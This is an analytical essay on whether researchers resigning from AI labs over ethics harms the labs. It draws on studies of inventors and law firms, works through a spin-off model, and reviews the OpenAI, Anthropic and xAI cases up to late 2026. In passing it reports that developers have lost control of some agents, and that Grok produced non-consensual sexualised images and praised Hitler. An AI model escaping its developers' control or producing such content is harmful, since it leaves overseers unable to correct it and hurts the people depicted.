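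*Filling the Gap*, a German study by Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022), suggests that an employer can prevent much of the damage from losing a researcher. It used the career records of more than 150,000 inventors, 845 of whom died unexpectedly while working in corporate research. Their collaborators became moderately less productive on average, but those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor showed no loss. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

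Poege and colleagues attribute this to bargaining power. The company needs someone to take over the unfinished work quickly, and the people who already know it are the obvious candidates, so they can ask for more resources and better conditions. These help offset the loss of their partner. Promotions were more likely when the dead inventor had held a senior post.

The companies may still have lost something, because the study measured only what the survivors produced. It leaves out the work the dead inventor would have done and the cost of giving the survivors more. But it is the most reassuring of these studies for employers, and the most like a lab's situation in that the employer had a strong interest in keeping the work going.

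### Leaving for a rival or a new company

Studies of researchers' deaths leave out the harm that someone who resigns can do to her old lab by joining a competitor, where she may lead work on its next model. They can also exaggerate what a lab loses when someone resigns, because people who change employers often stay in touch. Poege and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a lot of knowledge still passes between former collaborators after one of them moves.

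The harm from a departure also depends on where the person goes. *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) used US Census records linking employees to employers to follow people who left law firms. Well-paid employees were less likely to leave, but those who did were more likely to go to a newly founded firm. Moves to new firms hurt the old firm more than moves to established rivals did, even after adjusting for measurable differences between the people who left.

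Someone who leaves to found a firm may do more damage than someone who joins an established one, because a founder has reason to take colleagues, methods and clients with her. An established firm already has them. But the Census data can't show that the founders caused all of the harm. Lawyers may be quicker to start their own firm when they see that their current one is already in trouble. Law firms' clients also often follow a lawyer who leaves, whereas a company that pays for Claude or ChatGPT probably doesn't know who trained it.

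Firms that hire stars from rivals don't always gain what they hoped for. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 highly ranked stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The performance of those who changed banks fell by about 20% on average and hadn't returned to its old level five years later. Some drop is expected, because people who have just had their best year tend to do worse the next, wherever they work. But in *Can They Take It with Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda compared stars who moved with stars who stayed and still found a decline.

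The same paper found no significant decline among analysts who moved to a better-equipped bank or brought their team along. The decline was worst for those who moved alone or to a weaker bank. A star researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another with several colleagues, and has as many chips there, will therefore probably keep most of her abilities. This makes Meta's hiring of four OpenAI researchers on one Friday look sensible. A researcher who quits alone to join a small start-up may lose more.

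If a star does worse after moving to a rival lab, the rival probably gains less than her old lab lost, so the two labs' relative positions change less than they would if she had performed as well as before.

Tzabbar and Kehoe (2014), in *Can Opportunity Emerge from Disarray?*, found that after a star scientist left, biotechnology companies did less to develop the technologies they already knew and searched more in unfamiliar areas. This resembles the pattern in academic subfields, but the cause is less certain than when a scientist dies, since a scientist may well leave because the company has already decided to change direction. An AI lab in a close race could fall behind while exploring, even if the exploration eventually led to something better.

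### How disagreement creates competitors

Most studies of departures try to exclude the effect of people's reasons for leaving. Klepper and Thompson's *Disagreements and Intra-Industry Spinoffs* (2010) focuses on those reasons. It models why people leave a company to start another in the same industry, usually called a spin-off or spin-out. In the model, senior people disagree about the best strategy because they see different evidence and trust their own more than their colleagues'. The model doesn't require anyone to be greedy, dishonest or underpaid.

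A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Leader i thinks that the best policy is m_i, and her influence on decisions is w_i, with everyone's influence adding up to 1. The company settles on a weighted average of their views:

s = w_1·m_1 + w_2·m_2 + … + w_n·m_n

A leader thinks that the company's policy is a mistake, and that the cost of the mistake grows with the square of its distance from her own view. She leaves to found a company if

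b · (s − m_i)² > k

where b says how costly she thinks mistakes are and k is the cost of starting a company. The model needs no bad behaviour, only a large enough gap between what she believes and what the company does.

In an invented example, five leaders of an AI lab have equal influence but disagree about how much of the lab's compute should go to safety research. Three say 10%, one says 25% and one says 40%. The values of b and k are such that a leader quits when her view differs from the lab's policy by more than 10 percentage points.

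| | All five present | After the first exit | After the second exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's policy | 19% | 13.75% | 10% |
| Gap for the three who want 10% | 9 points | 3.75 points | 0 |
| Gap for the one who wants 25% | 6 points | 11.25 points | Gone |
| Gap for the one who wants 40% | 21 points | Gone | Gone |

At first, only the leader who wants 40% is unhappy enough to leave. Her exit moves the average further from the 25% that another leader wants, so he leaves too, though he had been content to stay. The remaining leaders all agree with the resulting policy, but neither of the two who left would have accepted it. The example illustrates Hirschman's point about exit and voice numerically, since each leader who leaves no longer has a vote on the policy.

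The model also explains why a takeover or a new chief executive can set off a wave of departures even if nobody's opinion changes. If one of the three who want 10% gains influence at the others' expense, the company's policy moves further from what a dissenter wants.

A well-known case from Silicon Valley fits this account. In 1957 eight researchers left William Shockley's semiconductor company, partly because they disliked his management and partly because he had turned from silicon transistors to a device they thought less promising. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which became enormously successful, while Shockley's company never did. The obvious case among AI labs is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI after disagreements about safety.

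Shockley's failure doesn't show how much the exits hurt him. If the eight were right about transistors, his company was heading for trouble anyway, and they left partly because of his bad decision. Disagreement makes the effect of departures even harder to isolate, because the people most likely to leave are those who think the company is making a mistake. If they are right, the company will do badly whether or not they stay, and if they are wrong, it may do better without the argument.

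An ethical dispute differs somewhat from a strategic one, because a leader who thinks her lab is endangering the public may leave even if she expects its strategy to make a lot of money. The model can accommodate this if b includes the harm she thinks the lab is doing to other people as well as the money it is losing. But then she can be right without the lab suffering commercially, so her departure is weaker evidence about its prospects.

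The cost of founding a company, k, is very large for anyone who wants to compete directly with a frontier lab, because the chips alone cost billions of dollars. Investors will pay much of that for a few famous people. Other researchers who seriously disagree with their lab are more likely to join a rival or a nonprofit than to start a new lab. Leaving to found a competitor, which did the most damage to law firms, is therefore mostly not an option for them.

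### Which of these findings carry over to AI labs

The clearest similarity between AI labs and the settings in these studies is that people do their best work with particular colleagues. Training a large model takes close cooperation over many months, and much of what a team knows about failed experiments is never published. A researcher's departure should therefore hurt her direct collaborators but hardly affect the rest of the lab.

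But team-specific capital takes time to build, and people at the labs haven't been there long. If the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, most working relationships at the company are younger than the ones Jaravel and colleagues studied. Losing a typical recent hire should therefore do little damage of this kind, while losing someone from the small group that has trained several generations of models together should do much more.

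The labs also face stronger competition for staff than almost any employer in these studies. This makes a departure more damaging, because the researcher can be contributing to a competitor within weeks. It also makes replacement easier, because the lab can hire from its competitors quickly with multimillion-dollar offers, which a German physics department in 1934 could not do.

Money can't always buy an equally good replacement, but it does make Waldinger's lasting losses less likely at a rich lab.

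The comparison is weakest on equipment. The departments in Waldinger's study needed laboratories and libraries, which cost far less than a modern data centre, and according to LSE's summary, science now depends much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. Anthropic spends more on research compute than on its entire staff. Losing a tenth of its chips in a fire might hurt it more than losing a tenth of its researchers, at least until it could buy new chips.

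When a researcher leaves, her chips stay behind for others to use. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often in fields where research needs expensive equipment, because the rules for access tend to favour insiders. They tried to test this with subfields that rely on large clinical trials and found effects of similar size, but they had too few cases to be sure. They also leave open whether their results apply to industrial research.

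None of the people in these studies had AI to help them. An AI agent can read a departed colleague's code, logs and notes in minutes and answer questions about them, which should preserve some knowledge that used to be lost. It helps less with that person's ideas, which scientists whose co-authors died seem to have missed most.

The delay before the damage appears may matter even more. In medicine, the damage took three or four years to show. It might appear sooner in AI research, but some of it could still come after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, when the lab may depend less on people.

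As a rough calculation, suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers, and one with 50 close collaborators leaves. If each collaborator's output falls by 8% to 15%, the range found for star scientists' co-authors and for co-inventors, the lab loses the output of 4 to 7.5 researchers, or less than 1% of its total, plus the leaver's own output. Losing 10% through collaborators' lower output would take 13 to 25 such departures, each affecting a separate circle of collaborators. It would take more if the lab made up for departures as well as the German companies did.

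The calculation treats all research as equally valuable, which suits papers and patents better than frontier models. An average loss of 1% could mean that nine departures in ten do almost no harm and one ruins a flagship model.

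## How AI labs fared after researchers left

The sixth premise is that losing researchers lowers a lab's performance. OpenAI lost one group of people at least partly over safety in 2020 and 2021, and another in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI had lost most of its founders by March 2026, though none of the reasons made public was mainly ethical. How these companies fared afterward is the most direct evidence available, but it is hard to interpret, partly because nobody has a good measure of a lab's performance.

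### Scores, releases, revenue and valuation

In late November, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). But these scores cover only released models, and a model can do well on tests and still annoy its users. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index and five points higher than the model it replaced, which scores 57 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*). Yet several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one wouldn't recommend it over Opus 5.5 for coding (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

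The pace of releases is easy to misread because companies choose their own version numbers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called GPT-5 a significant leap over all the company's earlier models. In the 29 months between them, OpenAI also released GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several reasoning models. Labs can also hold back finished models. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and decided not to release it.

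Revenue shows what customers will pay for, but the labs count it differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as an expense, while OpenAI, on some of these sales, records only its own $80. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that this explained why OpenAI's annualised revenue had appeared in the press as $70 billion when the company's own method gave $50 billion. (Annualised revenue takes a recent period, such as a month, and scales it up to a year.)

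Profits are an even worse guide to how a lab is doing. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.24 billion and its net loss as $104 billion. Mowshowitz explains that about $80 billion of losses in the first half came from the rising value of Anthropic's shares, which forced it to revalue notes that convert into them. The reported loss was therefore so large mainly because investors valued the company more highly. Anthropic's cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

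A lab's valuation reflects investors' expectations, so in principle it could change as soon as a key researcher leaves. But it also moves with interest rates, rumours and the general mood about AI, and even the basic figure can be unclear. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reported that Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion. A week later, Parekh put the valuation at about $1.2 trillion, counting only the traded shares.

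Even with a perfect measure, comparing two labs can overstate how much a departure hurt one of them, because people who leave one often join the other. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each improve by 10 points a year until a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, after which OpenAI improves by 9 and Anthropic by 11. The 2-point gap measures the change in their relative positions, but it is twice the 1-point drop in OpenAI's own yearly improvement.

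### The founding of Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. Several colleagues left around the same time, and in 2021 he and they founded Anthropic.

Unlike most people who have left a lab over ethics, many of them had worked on its best model. Six of the 31 authors of the GPT-3 paper became founders of Anthropic, including Tom Brown, whose name came first. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as it gets more compute. In their 2020 paper the error was proportional to

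compute^(−0.05)

so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Knowing this in advance made it much less of a gamble to spend a fortune on a large training run. Other founders had worked on safety and policy. They included Daniela Amodei, who had been a vice-president at OpenAI, Jack Clark, its policy director, and Chris Olah, who studied what goes on inside neural networks.

Anthropic's founders have said that safety was a main reason they left OpenAI. Dario Amodei has said his group believed that models would keep improving with more compute and that scaling alone wouldn't make them safe. Press reports linked their exit to OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and also denied that he had objected to selling products as such. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people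 you trust and carry out your own.

This makes it an ethical departure under the definition, but the founders also wanted control. OpenAI could probably have kept them only by letting them run its research, which is a much bigger concession than dropping a contract. The founders also have a commercial reason to emphasise safety now, because it is a large part of Anthropic's brand. OpenAI wrote in its farewell note that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, but Anthropic now has about $81 billion a year in revenue.

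### OpenAI and Anthropic since the split

OpenAI's research showed no visible harm for a long time after Anthropic's founders left. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month that Anthropic released its first Claude. OpenAI had kept Sutskever, Alec Radford and many of GPT-3's other authors. It had also published the scaling laws, so it didn't lose that knowledge when researchers left.

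The table compares annualised revenue at the two companies. Their executives gave the figures up to 2025, and the November 2026 figures come from Forlini and Parekh.

| End of | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 2024 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2025 | 20 | About 9 | 45% |
| November 2026 | 50, or about 70 by Anthropic's method | 81 | 116%, by Anthropic's method |

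The shares for earlier years mix the two accounting methods, which somewhat overstates Anthropic's share, but the trend is far too strong for that to explain it. Anthropic also loses less money. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss last quarter, $13.5 billion, exceeded Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion private round.

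Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are close in capability. They tie on Epoch AI's index, and Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The lead has changed hands often. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the previous three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. He attributed this to people disliking several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by about 50% over roughly the same period. OpenAI would have compared better with Anthropic in September than in December.

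### What the split cost OpenAI

OpenAI lost the work that these people would have done for it, and it gained a competitor that might not otherwise have existed.

OpenAI led the industry for roughly three years after the split, so any damage to its research was too small to end its lead. It might have led by more if the researchers had stayed, but nobody can observe the work they would have done there. OpenAI's directors evidently thought Amodei was hard to replace, because they reportedly asked him to take over and merge the two companies after dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, though he declined.

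Competition from Anthropic has cost OpenAI much more. If a quarter of Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, then by Anthropic's accounting method OpenAI would have annualised revenue of about $90 billion instead of $70 billion. The split would therefore be costing OpenAI 22% of the sales it could have had. The quarter is a guess. The true share could be higher, since the two companies sell very similar products, or lower, since Anthropic's coding tools attracted customers who might not have bought anything from OpenAI.

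Anthropic's success also came from its strategy and investors, not only from the people who left OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put the company ahead in June 2026 and credited its early focus on business customers, a strategy OpenAI could have chosen with its remaining staff. Anthropic also found investors who had chips. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes a deal for a million of Google's AI chips, and says that Google accepted a 15% limit on its stake and no voting rights to expand the chips' use. Meanwhile, OpenAI went through a leadership crisis in 2023 and lost more people in 2024, some of them to Anthropic.

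This split is also subject to selection bias, since people discuss it because Anthropic became enormous. Other former OpenAI leaders founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which are far smaller. In 2021, it was very unlikely that a spin-out would overtake OpenAI.

On a fair comparison, the split did little visible harm to OpenAI's research but seriously weakened the company's position about five years later. This is the best support for the sixth premise from any frontier lab. It also matches the finding from law firms that people who leave do more damage when they start a new company than when they join an established one.

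Anthropic's founding would be hard to repeat. The company raised $124 million in its first funding round, in 2021, and has since raised more than a thousand times as much. A group leaving a frontier lab today would need billions before it could train a competitive model. Anthropic's founders also left as a working team that included people who knew how to train large models, engineers who could build the systems, and an executive who could raise money. Very few of the people who have since resigned over ethics left with a team like that.

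### OpenAI's large training runs after 2024

GPT-4o came out on May 13, 2024, and Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned that week. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis that GPT-4o was still the last new frontier model for which OpenAI had successfully completed a full-scale pretraining run and "broadly deployed" the result. Together, these facts make it look as though OpenAI could no longer train large models after its best people left.

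The SemiAnalysis claim is narrower than it sounds, however. OpenAI did release a larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. It was very expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service within months, so it arguably wasn't "broadly deployed". The claim also leaves out reasoning models, which OpenAI made by giving existing models more training of a different kind. Patel and colleagues made the claim while praising Google's chips, on which Google had just trained Gemini 3, and they didn't blame the departures.

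Much better evidence became available on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of its pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted to help labs agree on shared safety standards, and admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. The figures also allow a rough test of whether the departures did any damage.

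The measure is called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give a model the start of a text, look up the probability it assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that really came next, and take the negative natural logarithm. Then average this over many tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N)

If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% at one position and 25% at the next, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04. A lower average is better. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability of e^(−1.04), or about 35%.

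OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Parekh read the scores below from OpenAI's chart.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (early 2026) | 0.87 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 0.83 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 0.78 | 46% |
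| GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.73 | 48% |

OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for years, then improved very quickly after February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI got from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than a year, which would have taken five years at the old rate.

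The slowdown in OpenAI's pretraining was real, but it began too early for the 2024 departures to have caused it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. By this measure, pretraining had stopped improving while Sutskever, Leike and the others were still at the company, and it recovered after they left.

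GPT-4.5 is an exception, and it is also evidence against blaming the departures. Mowshowitz notes that it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. So nine months after Sutskever resigned, OpenAI could still train a much better base model than GPT-4, but it couldn't run one cheaply enough for everyone to use.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because the test set was small. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In addition, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess, and the scores could hide real progress made around then. The resignations came in the same month, so the tokenizer change could make their effect harder to measure.

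### Other reasons for the slow years

OpenAI may have used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had found a better use for its chips. Reasoning models showed in late 2024 that post-training, the stages after pretraining, could produce large gains for relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that applying the same post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, or starting an even larger run, would have taken too long or used too many of the chips that OpenAI needed for experiments. On this account, OpenAI skipped a large run because it was in a hurry, and GPT-5 achieved what the company intended.

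The hardware for much larger training runs may also not have existed yet. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought people were dismissing pretraining before the labs' huge investments in data centres had produced anything. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute needs data centres that take years to build.

Other labs faced similar rumours. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, December 2024) discussed supposed failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic, where the model in question was Claude 3.5 Opus. Anthropic had just hired several of the people OpenAI lost, so if a shortage of talent had been the problem at OpenAI, Anthropic should have been the lab least likely to have it.

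None of this explains why Google and Anthropic were ahead by late 2025. Patel and colleagues called Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 the two best models in the world, and Altman warned OpenAI staff of "rough vibes". Google and Anthropic trained mostly on chips made by Google and Amazon, so better access to hardware could explain some of their lead. Better pretraining researchers could also explain some of it.

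### Which of the 2024 leavers could have mattered

The people who left OpenAI over ethics in 2024 mostly worked on safety and policy, so losing them is unlikely to have slowed pretraining. Suchir Balaji had collected training data, but he was one of many people doing that work.

Leike and John Schulman had more influence on products. Both had helped develop the post-training methods behind ChatGPT, and both left for Anthropic, although Schulman denied that ethics was the reason and stayed there for only about six months. OpenAI still did best in post-training, the area where their exits would have been most likely to hurt it. According to Mowshowitz, nearly all its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

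OpenAI also lost people who had set the direction of its research. Sutskever's reasons for leaving are unclear. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, both announced in September 2024 that they were leaving. Radford, who had led the original GPT models, left at the end of the year to do independent research. Murati, McGrew and Radford did not publicly cite an ethical dispute. Of these departures, Sutskever's and Radford's could most plausibly have hurt pretraining, and perhaps they delayed its recovery.

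OpenAI had a strong replacement for Sutskever in Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4 and became chief scientist on the day Sutskever's exit was announced. The pretraining record Pachocki published in 2026 includes the recovery under him. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

OpenAI's annualised revenue also kept growing, more than tripling in 2025 and reaching about $50 billion by the autumn of 2026, but then it stalled. Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report that it was roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and 20% below the company's plan, partly because customers didn't like GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The 2024 departures are an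 unlikely cause of the stall, which came two and a half years later and just after OpenAI's fastest recorded improvement in pretraining.

On a fair comparison, the 2024 departures over ethics had no visible effect on OpenAI's capability or revenue, but they may still have had an effect. OpenAI's revenue grew about 10% a month in 2025, and at that rate a three-month delay leaves a company with 26% less revenue on any given day than it would otherwise have had. Outsiders could easily miss a delay of that length because they don't know when a model was supposed to be ready.

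### xAI, which lost nearly all its founders

xAI is a useful contrast because it lost far more of its leadership than OpenAI ever did, mostly for reasons that seem to have had little to do with ethics. Musk started the company in 2023 with 11 other founders. By February 11, 2026, six of the twelve had gone, as Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus*. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, had moved to OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin had started a venture capital firm, and Greg Yang had left for health reasons. Christian Szegedy had left a year earlier. The two most recent were Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety and said he would remain a friend of the team.

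More founders left over the next few weeks. When Guodong Zhang, who ran image generation, announced his exit on March 12, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen then remained with Musk, which makes nine departures. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* counts ten, and adds that xAI was cutting staff and had announced a rebuild at least once before.

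Musk admitted that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was behind its competitors at coding, and he hired two senior people from the coding start-up Cursor to help close the gap by the middle of 2026. There is little sign that the effort worked. In June, Axios placed Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, only Anthropic's models ranked above it on Artificial Analysis' index. By late November, Parekh was describing Anthropic and OpenAI as the only two contenders at the frontier.

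xAI lost most of its founders and stayed behind its competitors. But Grok was already behind when most of them left, and its weakness may have been why they left, or why Musk wanted them gone. When Musk said xAI was built wrong, he was criticizing the people who built it. The public record doesn't show whether losing them helped fix the company or whether he was blaming them for a problem that their departures had made worse.

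xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025 and with SpaceX in February 2026. Nolan reports that sceptics saw the second merger as a way to pay for xAI's chips and power. The two mergers and the reported arguments over the pace of product development would have unsettled staff at any company. Governments were also investigating Grok after it produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and a few months earlier it had praised Hitler. Some of the researchers may have objected to this privately, but none of the founders whose reasons Nolan gives mentioned it.

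A lack of compute doesn't seem to have been xAI's problem. Transformer described Colossus, the company's data centre in Memphis, as probably the only single site large enough for the biggest training runs then under discussion. This supports the idea that chips can't make up for a shortage of good researchers, although bad management could also explain xAI's difficulties.

Investors didn't seem to mind the departures, but the evidence is weak. The SpaceX deal valued xAI at $250 billion, but Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so the price is a poor guide to what xAI was worth. SpaceX then raised $75 billion on the stock market in June. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) describes a complaint from SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, that SpaceX's filing hadn't mentioned the founders' departures. SOC thought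 SpaceX should have considered whether xAI had lost value, a check that accountants call impairment testing. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before, but its question was reasonable. People who bought the shares were mainly buying a rocket and satellite business, so their enthusiasm is little help in judging whether xAI had lost value.

xAI's departures and its weak results probably had common causes, and the departures may well have made the results worse. Determining by how much would take a much closer look inside the company. The OpenAI cases call for similar caution, because if xAI's founders had mentioned safety in their farewell posts, many people would now cite the same evidence as proof that unethical labs fall behind.

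| Who left | Why | What followed | Other explanations | Strength of the causal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020–21: Dario Amodei and colleagues, including builders of GPT-3 | Mainly safety, plus a wish to run their own lab | OpenAI led for about three years. Anthropic overtook it in revenue in 2026 | Anthropic's focus on business customers, its supply of chips, OpenAI's leadership crisis | Weak for harm to OpenAI's research, fairly strong for harm to its position |
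| OpenAI, 2024: Leike and other safety and policy staff | Safety for some, mixed or unstated for others | Rapid revenue growth and strong post-training | More chips, new hires, the boom in demand for AI | Very weak for any loss of capability |
| OpenAI, 2024: Sutskever, Murati, McGrew, Radford | Unclear, or no stated ethical dispute | Pretraining stayed flat until 2026, then improved quickly | Pretraining was already flat in 2023; waiting for data centres; a shift to reasoning models | Weak, though a delay is possible |
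| xAI, 2024–26: at least nine of twelve founders | Health, new ventures, jobs elsewhere, mostly unstated | A promised rebuild, and no return to the front by late 2026 | Grok was already behind; two mergers, scandals, management | Moderate for some harm, very weak for harm caused by ethics |

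## Whether leaving makes a lab safer or slower

When people leave a lab over ethics, it mostly loses safety staff. Outside the lab, those who leave may also strengthen its watchdogs, alarm the public or start another competitor.

### What the next hire makes up for

How much a team loses when someone leaves depends on her replaceability. Suppose a researcher produces 1% of her team's output. After she quits, her post stays empty for three months, and then the lab hires someone 80% as good. The team loses 0.25% of its yearly output while the post is empty and another 0.15% over the next nine months, because her successor produces a fifth less than she did. The first-year loss is therefore 0.4%. In general,

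first-year loss = s · (1 − r · (1 − v))

where s is the leaver's share of the output, v is the fraction of the year the post stays empty, and r is how good the successor is compared with her. From the second year on, the loss is s · (1 − r), or 0.2% a year in this example.

The loss is larger if her skill is rare. If the lab needs nine months to find a replacement who is half as good, it loses 0.875% in the first year. The formula also leaves out colleagues who follow her. If two equally productive colleagues go too, the original 0.4% loss triples to 1.2%, and finding three such people at once is harder than finding one. The formula also leaves out a drop in her collaborators' own work, like the one found in the studies of scientists and inventors who died.

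The formula overstates the loss if colleagues cover for her while the post is empty, or if her project was going to fail anyway. If her successor is 20% better than she was, the team loses only 0.1% in the first year and gains 0.2% in each year after that.

Output is a poor measure of some safety jobs, though. A successor might run just as many tests for dangerous behaviour but be less willing to tell a manager that a launch should wait. By the formula, he would be a perfect replacement, but the lab would be less safe. A worried researcher who expects a successor like that has a reason to stay even if he would match her output.

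### Who remains

Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers object to its course, and 50 of them leave. Objectors then make up 50 of the remaining 950, so their share falls from 10% to 5.3%. When people leave over a policy, the remaining staff are on average more favourable to it, which is called the composition effect. If the lab fills the 50 posts with people who don't object, the objectors' share drops to 5%.

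Such a small change can matter when small groups make decisions. If the lab picks five researchers at random to review a launch, the chance that at least one of them objects to the lab's direction falls from 41% to 24%.

Researchers who leave can undo the effect by persuading colleagues who stay. In this example, the share of objectors returns to 10% if 45 of the 900 previously content researchers, or one in twenty, change their minds. No lab has a public count of objectors, so whether this happens is unknown. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of what he said, but they seem to have held those views already. His exit may have led existing objectors to speak up without creating new ones.

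A lab can also lose objectors without anyone leaving, because people who stay may come round to the company's view. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes something like this at Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh was there from October 2024 until around the end of August 2026. He worked on reinforcement learning and rose to lead a research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He had doubts while he worked there, but he only recognised how much he had been rationalising after he left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, safety researchers and journalists.

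### Bengio's case for leaving

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Its argument has roughly six premises.

1. AI could cause a catastrophe, and no level of that risk is acceptable. Developers have already lost control of some of their agents.
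2. The companies won't slow down enough by themselves. Their chief executives talk about the danger, but they also have shareholders and believe they are in a race.
3. Being more responsible than the competition is no excuse, because no company or country is prepared to build this technology safely.
4. Governments aren't on track to regulate it in time, even though the companies are asking them to.
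5. Safety work inside the companies doesn't slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of shipping the next model.
6. People who leave have somewhere better to go, such as LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design.

He concludes that researchers who put safety first should leave. He says he isn't judging those who stay, and grants that they have real reasons, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also admits that for years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it, because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and he fears that those who stay are doing the same.

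Many who stay accept the first premise and much of the second and fourth, as Hubinger's public statements show. They mostly dispute the last two. Even if the fifth premise is true, it isn't necessarily a reason to leave, because safety work that doesn't slow the race could still make the models less dangerous.

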